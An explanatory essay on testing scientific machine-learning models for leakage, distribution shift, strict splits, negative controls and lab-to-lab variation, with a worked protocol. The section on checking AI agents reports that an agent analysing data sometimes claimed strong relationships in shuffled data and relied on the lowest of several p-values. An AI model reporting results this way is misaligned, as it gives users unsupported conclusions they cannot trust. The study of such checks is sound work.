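On TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets, TabPFN-3 won more than 80% of its comparisons with tuned ensembles of boosted trees, which have long been the standard choice for tabular data. It won 56% of its comparisons with AutoGluon, which combines many models and was given four hours of tuning. It also ranked first on average across 274 datasets from another benchmark, TALENT. That comparison left out 26 datasets that developers had used while designing TabPFN or a rival, TabICLv2, because a prior designed around the test datasets would give a model an unfair advantage.

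Prior Labs ran these comparisons itself, and the averages include tables with up to 100,000 rows, so they are only a rough guide to a table with 300. But university researchers also place TabPFN and the similar TabICL among the best current methods for prediction from tables (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, *When to Trust a PFN*, 2026). Scientists already use these models. For example, *Systematic Study of Proton, Two-Proton, Alpha, and Cluster Radioactivity Half-Lives* (2026) applies TabPFN alongside a physical model of nuclear decay.

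### Performance under distribution shift

Most priors draw the labelled context rows and the test rows of each table from the same process. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the network is therefore trained to make predictions for new cases that resemble the labelled ones, and can fail without warning when they do not.

*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) independently tested nine such models, including TabPFN-3, on predicting loan repayment, voter turnout and high lead levels in children's blood. For turnout, the labelled rows came from parts of the United States outside the South, and the out-of-distribution test rows came from the South. AUC was 0.003 to 0.060 lower out of distribution than in distribution, depending on the kind of shift. Models with higher in-distribution scores also tended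 to do better out of distribution.

These falls are modest, but Loza and colleagues did not run any older method on the same data, so their test cannot show whether pretraining made predictions more or less robust. The smallest training set had 2,220 rows. Their comparison of models pretrained on real and synthetic data is also unreliable, because they counted TabPFN-3 as pretrained on real data, although Prior Labs trained it only on synthetic tables.

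Developers can add shifts to the prior. TabPFN-3's prior includes tasks in which the test rows come from different conditions, and Prior Labs gives a simple example in which the model extrapolates successfully. But the extrapolation depends on the kinds of shift the developers simulated. An earlier attempt, Drift-Resilient TabPFN, learned from processes that change over time. When Nguyen and colleagues tested it on 14 datasets, it still lost accuracy under shift, and it made predictions worse on three of them.

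One proposed warning system needs no labels for the new cases. It briefly retrains the model's final part to contradict its original predictions on the new cases while staying accurate on a small labelled set. If the new cases resemble the labelled ones, these goals conflict and the error on the labelled set stays high. An unusually low error therefore suggests that the new cases are different. The method matched or beat 15 others at detecting harmful shifts, although the proof behind it applies only to very large shifts.

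### When the pretraining data contain the test cases

A model pretrained on public scientific data may have memorised real test cases, and removing them from the fine-tuning data does not remove them from the pretraining data. Pretraining only on synthetic tables avoids this problem because the tables contain no real cases.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Precision Protein-Ligand Affinity Prediction Benchmark*, looked for this kind of leakage in Boltz-2, a co-folding model that also predicts binding strength. They compared DAVIS, a dataset of drug molecules tested against kinases (a large family of enzymes), with Boltz-2's training structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive.

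| | Number in DAVIS | Also in Boltz-2's Protein Data Bank structures |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins | 444 | 246 (55%) |
| Ligands | 72 | 47 (65%) |
| Protein–ligand pairs | 31,824 | 119 (0.4%) |

The overlap is in structures, not binding strengths. Wu and colleagues retrained Boltz-2's binding-strength predictor from scratch on DAVIS, so it could not have retained binding strengths from its original training. The few shared pairs also cannot explain much of its performance. But a split that holds out "new" proteins and ligands may contain many that the structural part was trained on. The counts include only exact matches, so they miss close relatives.

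On the strictest split, where both the proteins and the ligands differed from those in the DAVIS training data, Boltz-2's predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.58, compared with 0.12 for DeepDTA, a simpler network without pretraining. When only the protein's modification was new, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.80 for Boltz-2 and 0.81 for DeepDTA. Pretraining seems to help most when the test cases differ most from the DAVIS training data, but Wu and colleagues warn that the overlap probably inflates Boltz-2's scores. Comparing its errors on the 47 shared ligands with those on the other 25 would help estimate by how much.

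Another of their tests is harder to pass by knowing only the original protein. They trained the models on unmodified proteins, then had them predict how strongly the same ligand binds to different modified versions. Boltz-2 had an average squared error of 0.79. Using the measured value for the unmodified protein as the prediction gave a lower error of 0.61.

### Does Boltz-2 recognise ligands or binding?

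*Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* (Adury, Tiwary and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Boltz-2 could rank binding molecules above non-binding ones. It measured enrichment, the proportion of binders among the top 30% of ranked molecules divided by the proportion among all of them. Random ranking gives 1, and the maximum in this test is about 3.3.

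Across four proteins, enrichment was higher when the binders more closely resembled molecules in ChEMBL, a major source of Boltz-2's training data. For JAK2, a kinase, enrichment was about 3.2, and 57% of the binders shared more than 90% of their structure with a training molecule. For AmpC, a bacterial enzyme, Boltz-2 did worse than a standard docking program.

Four proteins are too few to establish a general relationship, so Adury and colleagues also altered the binding sites of JAK2 and a second protein, the alpha-2A receptor. In separate tests, they removed the side chains that hold the ligand, filled the site with bulky ones, or reversed its charges and polarity. A model that relied on the fit between protein and ligand should then rank the molecules at random. Enrichment was still 1.5 to 2.5 for JAK2 and 1.3 to 2.0 for the receptor.

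Boltz-2 can therefore identify likely binders from the ligand alone, which agrees with Bret and colleagues' finding that its classifications persisted when the protein was mutated. It may remember individual molecules, or it may have learned features that kinase inhibitors share, which would be useful for finding more of them. The enrichment for altered JAK2 was below the 3.2 reported for the intact protein, so the binding site may have had some influence. Adury and colleagues did not measure binding to the altered proteins. They were also proposing a rival method, which they expected to pass the same test but did not run on it.

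### Learning a simulator's errors

When labelled observations are scarce or do not exist, scientists can train a model on simulations. The model's test score then measures how well it predicts the simulator's output, including any errors in it.

Solt, Pober and Bach (2026) studied this problem in *Mitigating Simulator Dependence in AI Parameter Inference for the Epoch of Reionization*, which covers the period when light from the first galaxies ionised the hydrogen between them. Their networks use maps of the radio signal from neutral hydrogen to estimate how long this took, measured as a difference in redshift. They used four simulators, three of them versions of the same program, and treated each in turn as a stand-in for the real universe. Every network had 62,837 parameters and 2,400 training examples, however many simulators supplied them.

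| Simulators used in training | Mean squared error on those simulators | Mean squared error on unseen simulators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

When trained on one simulator, the model had a typical error of 0.1 on that simulator and almost 0.6 on unseen ones. Training on three simulators cut the average squared error on unseen simulators by about 60%, but it was still far higher than on the simulators used in training.

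Solt and colleagues attribute the improvement to diversity, which leads a network to rely on what the simulators have in common. Part of the improvement may simply be that a network trained on more simulators is more likely to have learned from a close relative of the test simulator. Two of the simulators differ only in how they mark ionised regions, and networks trained on one predicted the other well. But this can't explain every gain. The error on the third version of the program fell from 0.28 to 0.20 when the team replaced half of a network's training data with examples from the fourth and least similar simulator. The results were inconclusive on whether training on more of the other simulators improved predictions for the fourth.

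Training on several simulators can reduce the influence of errors that differ between them. But if the same wrong assumption about the early universe is built into all of them, the network will learn it, and testing on a held-out simulator will not reveal the problem. The simulated maps also contained no instrument noise or interference from nearer sources, so real observations would be even harder for the network.

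### Emulators and confirmation bias

An emulator is a model trained to reproduce a slow simulation quickly. Hogg and Villar argue that emulators can amplify confirmation bias, even if their errors favour no particular conclusion. They imagine two cosmology experiments that are practical only with an emulator, one of which gives the expected result while the other contradicts accepted physics. Scientists will be much more willing to run a full simulation to check the surprising result, so an emulator error that produces an expected result is more likely to go undetected.

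Suppose that 90 of 100 experiments should agree with an accepted theory and ten should contradict it, but emulator errors reverse one in ten results in each group. Nine results then wrongly contradict the theory, and one wrongly agrees with it. If scientists recheck only the results that surprise them, the 18 that contradict the theory, they will correct the nine errors among them but miss the result that wrongly agrees.

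Ordinary simulations also take a lot of computation, so scientists already check them selectively. Hogg and Villar argue, however, that an emulator greatly reduces the computation needed for the original analysis, which widens the gap between that and the computation needed for a full check. Checking is also more important with an emulator because it does not compute exactly what the simulation does.

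A better reply to their argument is that scientists can choose some results to recheck at random, before seeing them. In the example, rechecking 20 of the 100 would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one reversed result. It would also estimate the error rate in a way that does not depend on which results looked surprising. Hogg and Villar are right that no finite set of tests can cover every starting condition, and a random check would probably miss the one hidden surprise. In cosmology, even a few full analyses may be impractical. Where they are feasible, though, random checks let scientists use an emulator without rechecking only the results they doubt.

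### Telling transferred knowledge from remembered answers

An average improvement from pretraining does not show which molecules the model predicts better. Suppose pretraining cuts the chemistry team's average error from 0.9 to 0.6 log units, and half the test molecules have close relatives in the pretraining data. The error might have fallen to 0.3 for those molecules and stayed at 0.9 for the rest, or fallen to 0.6 for both groups. Only the second result would be evidence that the model will help with an unfamiliar chemical series.

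The team can check this by training the same design with and without pretraining and comparing the errors separately for familiar and unfamiliar molecules. ATOMICA's features pass a version of this test in *Generalization Beyond Benchmarks*. They didn't help on the standard benchmark (the correlation was 0.808 with them and 0.815 without), but they slightly improved the average on unseen groups of proteins. Memorised answers would have helped on the benchmark but not on the unseen groups. ATOMICA's pretraining data did include some of the same structures, but it contained no binding strengths to memorise.

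If the developers do not disclose their pretraining data, the team can test the model on molecules measured after those data were collected. A recent date is not enough, since a new molecule may differ from an old one by a single atom. The most informative tests are measured cases where copying a close relative's known value would give the wrong answer, such as a mutation that greatly weakens binding.

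## Which tests show whether a model will work where it is needed?

A useful test holds out cases that differ from the training data in the same ways as the cases researchers want to predict. A team therefore has to decide what it wants to claim before it splits the data.

| Where the team will use the model | What to hold out | What the test can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| More molecules from known series | Random molecules | Any change in conditions |
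| A new chemical series | Whole series, or clusters of similar molecules | Relatives that the similarity measure overlooks |
| A new protein | Whole protein families | Ligands familiar from other proteins |
| A new laboratory | All data from some laboratories | Methods that all the laboratories share |
| A new region | Whole regions of the map | Similar conditions on both sides of a border |
| Next year's cases | All data after a cut-off date | Near-copies of older cases, and later changes |

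A team that plans to send a new chemical series to a new laboratory has to hold out both at once.

Some data come in natural groups. *FIRE-GNN* (2025) predicts the surface properties of crystals using thin slabs cut from larger crystals. Slabs from one crystal can be almost identical, so its split keeps them together in either the training set or the test set. Where there are no natural groups, an algorithm can cluster similar cases, but the clusters depend on how it measures similarity. *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) warns that clustering by a material's overall features can leave similar local arrangements of atoms in both sets.

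*Benchmarking bandgap prediction in semiconductors under experimental and realistic evaluation settings* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of splitting 1,705 measured bandgaps into training and test sets. The bandgap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current in a semiconductor. With a random split, the average error was 24% to 30% of the true value, depending on the model. Errors were larger when the test held out whole material families, groups of the periodic table or types of crystal. Holding out combinations of elements made the least difference, probably because the training set still contained most of the same elements in other combinations. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which errors on structurally unfamiliar materials were up to five times the usual figure.

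### When a strict split misleads

A strict split can be arbitrary, because a group that differs by some chemical rule is not necessarily harder to predict. Yu and colleagues divided materials by 15 rules, such as whether they are oxides or have cubic crystals, and held out the smaller group each time. They tested 264 combinations of a rule, a property and a network design, and the error was higher on the held-out group in only 153 (58%).

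A strict split can also leave too little training data. *Stoichiometric cluster learning for few-shot property prediction of multi-ionic integrated energetic materials* (2026) covers only 25 materials. Holding out those that contain perchlorate leaves eight for training and 17 for testing. A high error could mean that the perchlorates differ from the training materials or that eight examples are too few. Training on eight materials chosen at random would help separate the two explanations.

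To check whether a split is too strict, the chemistry team can calculate the distance from each molecule it plans to make to the closest training molecule. It can then choose test groups with a similar range of distances from their own training data. If the team will measure a few molecules from the new series before relying on the model, the test should allow that many measurements from each test group.

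### Counting groups instead of rows

Extra test cases from the same groups may add little precision to a score, as with repeated rows from the same patients. *Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* tested GEMS on 5,454 complexes from only seven groups of protein pockets. The correlation averaged 0.470 across the groups but ranged from 0.236 to 0.717. Treating the groups as a random sample of proteins gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.32 to 0.62 for the average. Treating all 5,454 complexes as independent would give about 0.45 to 0.49, which is far too narrow for a claim about new proteins.

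### Negative controls

A negative control is a test in which a sound procedure should find nothing. The most common one shuffles the labels, which breaks the link between inputs and outcomes, and then repeats the analysis. If *k* of *B* shuffled runs score at least as well as the real one, the *p*-value is

$$p=\frac{1+k}{1+B}$$

With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

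The team has to repeat the whole analysis, including feature selection, after each shuffle of the diagnoses, or it will miss leaks in the steps it leaves out. In the schizophrenia recordings, each person contributed many segments with the same diagnosis. Shuffling the labels segment by segment would hide the leak, because recognising a person would no longer reveal the label. If the team instead shuffles diagnoses between people and gives all of a person's segments the same new label, a model that recognises people will still score well on a split by segment, which exposes the leak. No kind of shuffling exposes the surgical ink shortcut, because shuffled diagnoses are unrelated to the ink.

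Another control removes the inputs that a model should need, as Graber and colleagues did when they trained GEMS without protein information. In *Clever Materials*, Jablonka (2026) used one model to predict a paper's authors, journal and year from the chemical features of the material it reported. A second model then predicted the material's properties from those guesses alone.

This second model was 90.0% accurate at identifying the most efficient 10% of perovskite solar cells, and a model that used the chemistry directly was 89.9% accurate. But always answering "no" would also be about 90% accurate. Jablonka's baseline made both models look better than they were because it picked answers at random in proportion to the class sizes, which is only about 82% accurate. The control was more informative for the colour of light-emitting molecules, where predictions from the guesses were better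 than always predicting the average but worse than predictions from the chemistry. For battery capacity, predictions from the guesses were no better than always predicting the average.

The guesses may contain real chemical information because they come from chemical features, so a good score does not prove that the original model relies on a shortcut. Holding out all the work of some research groups is a more direct test.

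A nearest-neighbour lookup like the one Graber and colleagues wrote is a useful third control. If a network does no better than this lookup on the chosen split, the test gives no evidence that the network has learned more than similarity to the training examples.

### Checking an AI agent's conclusions

Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, adapted the shuffling control for AI agents that analyse data on their own. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no research question. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes). The procedure for each dataset was as follows:

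1. Make changes that should not affect the answer, such as adding irrelevant columns, hiding the column names or telling the agent that the answer is probably yes. Run the agent 20 times with each of five such changes.
2. Shuffle every column separately, which destroys all relationships in the data, and run the agent another 100 times with the same changes.
3. Test whether the average answer on the real data is significantly above 50 (the Yes check).
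4. Measure how much the answers on real and shuffled data overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. The overlap has to be below 0.2 (the Overlap check).

Five datasets passed both checks and five failed both. The other dataset, on Californian schools, had an average answer of 55.8 and passed the Yes check, but failed the other check with an overlap of 0.28. A dataset on mortgages had a lower average, 53.5, but passed both checks with an overlap of 0.10. For every dataset, including the six that failed at least one check, at least one run on the real data gave a positive answer. A user who ran the agent once could therefore have reached an unsupported conclusion.

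The agent sometimes reported a strong relationship even in shuffled data. In some cases it misinterpreted statistical significance, and in others it ran several tests and relied on the one with the lowest *p*-value. Asking an agent how stable a conclusion was did not help much. Its estimates of how often a repeat analysis would give a more positive answer correlated with the actual rate at 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

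The checks measure whether an agent responds consistently to patterns in the data, but a consistent answer can still be wrong. For example, an agent that always overlooks the same confounding variable could pass both checks. The Yes check also becomes more significant with more runs, even though the dataset stays the same size. The study mainly tested one agent, on public datasets it may have seen in training.

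### Testing co-folding models on unpublished structures

A prospective test rules out many kinds of leakage, because the outcomes do not exist when the researchers fix their predictions. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) came close to running such a test on the models that Masters and colleagues had tested on altered proteins. While searching for drugs, Kim and Correy's team had determined the structures of 551 ligands bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. They had not published these structures, which were all newer than the models' training data.

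The researchers chose the ligands from structures they had already solved, so the test was blind but not strictly prospective. They gave AlphaFold3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2 only the protein's sequence and each ligand's chemical formula. For comparison, they used DOCK3.7, a standard docking program that fits ligands into a fixed protein structure. They used the 489 clearest structures as the reference.

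| Method | Ligands placed within 2 ångströms of the measured position |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold3 and Chai-1 | About 70% |
| Boltz-2 | 53% |
| DOCK3.7 | 40% |

AlphaFold3's errors had no meaningful correlation with how closely a ligand resembled those in its training data, so copying the nearest known ligand does not explain its success. But Mac1 was already well studied, as public databases held structures of up to 326 of the team's earlier ligands. The test so far supports using these models for new ligands on a well-studied protein, not for new proteins.

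The models did much worse at predicting how the protein changes shape. Some ligands open a loop in Mac1 or twist part of its backbone. AlphaFold3 predicted none of the 20 open structures and four of the 19 twisted ones, and it predicted a twist in eight cases where there was none. It often placed the ligand correctly even when it got the protein's shape wrong. This fits Masters and colleagues' finding that the models can reproduce familiar binding positions without responding properly to the pocket's shape.

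Kim and colleagues also measured the binding strength of 202 of the ligands. Boltz-2's predictions had a correlation of 0.6 with these measurements, the best of any method. But most of the predictions overestimated binding strength, and the average error was 1.19 log units. Predicting the average strength for every ligand would have given an error of 0.68. After the team corrected Boltz-2's predictions with a straight line fitted to the measurements, the error fell to 0.54. A team with no measurements could use Boltz-2's ranking of the ligands but could not make this correction.

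The researchers then used three earlier virtual screens, in which docking had ranked between 138 million and 1.7 billion molecules before chemists tested a selection. They checked whether each method's scores could separate the molecules that bound from those that did not.

| Target | Molecules tested | Binders | AUC of docking | AUC of Boltz-2 | AUC of AlphaFold3 confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
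| σ₂ receptor | 506 | 201 | 0.788 | 0.838 | 0.561 |
| AmpC, a bacterial enzyme | 1,293 | 247 | 0.765 | 0.681 | 0.605 |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 541 | 205 | About 0.71 | About 0.71 | 0.464 |

Only the docking scores were computed before the experiments. The results for D4 and σ₂ appeared in 2019 and 2021, before the 2023 cut-off for Boltz-2's training structures, so its training data may have included some of them. The AmpC results appeared in 2025, and Boltz-2 did worse than docking on them, as it had in Adury and colleagues' test.

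Kim and colleagues think the comparison favoured docking because docking had chosen the molecules. But it also means that many of the non-binders were molecules that docking had ranked too high. The chemists had deliberately included some molecules with poor docking scores, which makes the comparison fairer.

The earlier doubts about co-folding models were partly justified. AlphaFold3 and Chai-1 were more useful for predicting how known binders fit into Mac1 than tests on altered proteins might suggest. But AlphaFold3's confidence was a poor predictor of which new molecules would bind, and Boltz-2 was not consistently better than docking, which is about 10,000 times faster.

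### When laboratories disagree

Even a perfect model can seem to fail if the laboratory that tests it measures differently from those that supplied the training data. In 2026, four American laboratories tested the same rhodium catalyst using a protocol they had agreed in advance, but they got different amounts of carbon monoxide, the desired product, and methane, an unwanted by-product (Zandonella, 2026, *For AI to drive science discoveries, highly reproducible data is key*). One of the main causes was differences in how hard they shook or stirred the mixture. The results became more consistent after the laboratories standardised their methods further.

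In Penn State's *Variations between labs can misinform scientific AI models, team reports* (2026), study co-author Robert Rioux describes the research as the first of its kind to quantify differences between laboratories for solid catalysts. Laboratories can sometimes avoid such differences. In a project described by CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, four laboratories agreed on detailed test conditions and then obtained consistent results from devices that use electricity to convert carbon dioxide.

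Suppose repeated measurements in one laboratory vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 log units, and each laboratory has a constant offset that varies between laboratories with a standard deviation of 0.4. In a new laboratory, a model that predicted the true binding strengths exactly would have a typical error of √(0.3² + 0.4²), or 0.5. On a random split, a model could reduce this error to 0.3 by also learning each laboratory's offset, but that would not help in a new laboratory. If the new laboratory measures a few reference compounds that other laboratories have already tested, researchers can estimate its offset and correct for it.

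### Do warnings and checklists catch failures?

Ideally, a team would know which predictions to distrust before measuring anything. Yu and colleagues tested 15 detectors that score how unusual a material is for a trained network, for example by its distance from the nearest training materials. The best detector had an average AUC of only 0.531 for telling held-out groups from familiar materials, partly because many held-out groups were no harder to predict than familiar materials. Detectors based on distance or density worked better on groups where the network's error rose more.

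In a more practical test, the team discarded the materials that each detector rated most unusual and measured how much the remaining predictions improved. The detectors caught some bad predictions but missed most of them, averaging between 0.14 and 0.37 on a scale where discarding at random scores 0 and discarding the worst predictions first scores 1.

Confidence scores did better in the Mac1 study, where their AUC for separating correct from incorrect ligand positions was about 0.75 for all three co-folding models. But a score that works for one purpose can fail for another. AlphaFold3's confidence was little help in finding binders, and Boltz-2's predicted binding strength had an AUC of only 0.54 for identifying correct positions. A team should check that a warning signal predicts errors in its own held-out groups before relying on it.

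Reporting checklists can catch mistakes that don't show up in a model's score. Kapoor and Narayanan's model info sheet requires researchers to explain why their analysis has no leakage. According to Princeton University, the sheets would have exposed the leaks in all four faulty papers on civil war. This is weak evidence, since Kapoor and Narayanan already knew about the errors. A fairer trial would give the sheets to reviewers who did not know which papers were faulty. The sheets are also voluntary and cover only leakage, and no one can verify the answers without working code.

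### A protocol for 300 measurements from 12 laboratories

Suppose the chemistry team's 300 measurements come from 12 laboratories, with 25 molecules each. The team wants to predict binding strength for a new chemical series that a thirteenth laboratory will measure. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Write down the claim.** Before training anything, the team records the intended use, the largest acceptable error and the simplest method that the new model has to beat. For example, it might require a typical error below 0.8 log units and a clear improvement over penalised linear regression.
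2. **Estimate the noise.** The team finds molecules that several laboratories have measured and calculates how much the results differ. If the laboratories typically differ by more than the acceptable error, the team needs better measurements before it needs a better model.
3. **Hold out one laboratory at a time.** For each of the 12 rounds, the team also removes from the training set every molecule that belongs to the same series as one in the held-out laboratory. It repeats the round after removing the same number of molecules at random, to see how much of any rise in error comes from having less data.
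4. **Choose settings inside each round.** The team uses nested cross-validation and keeps laboratories and series together in the inner splits too. The baselines are the training average, a nearest-neighbour lookup and penalised linear regression, with comparable tuning where they need it.
5. **Run negative controls.** The team shuffles the labels within each laboratory and repeats the whole analysis. If the model still beats the average on a random split, it is probably recognising laboratories from their molecules. The team also trains a model on molecular weight and publication year alone, to see how much it can predict without the chemical structure.
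6. **Compare the results by laboratory.** Suppose the network's error is 0.10 log units lower than that of linear regression on average, and this difference has a standard deviation of 0.15 across the 12 laboratories. The 95% interval for the improvement is then about 0.005 to 0.195. With only four laboratories and the same spread, it would run from −0.14 to 0.34. Both intervals are slightly too narrow because the rounds share training data.
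7. **Test the final model prospectively.** The team trains it on all 300 measurements and publishes its predictions for 40 new molecules from at least four new series. The molecules should include some that the model expects to bind weakly, or the test will not reveal binders that it misses. The thirteenth laboratory then measures all 40, along with a few reference compounds, without seeing the predictions.

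If the 40 errors are independent, the team can estimate the typical error to within about 22% either way. Errors within a series are probably related, which would make the uncertainty larger. The team should report the error with and without the correction from the reference compounds, and should not adjust the model and test it again on the same 40 molecules. A good result would support using the model for similar new series in that laboratory. Before using it in another laboratory, the team would need to measure the reference compounds there and test at least a few new predictions.
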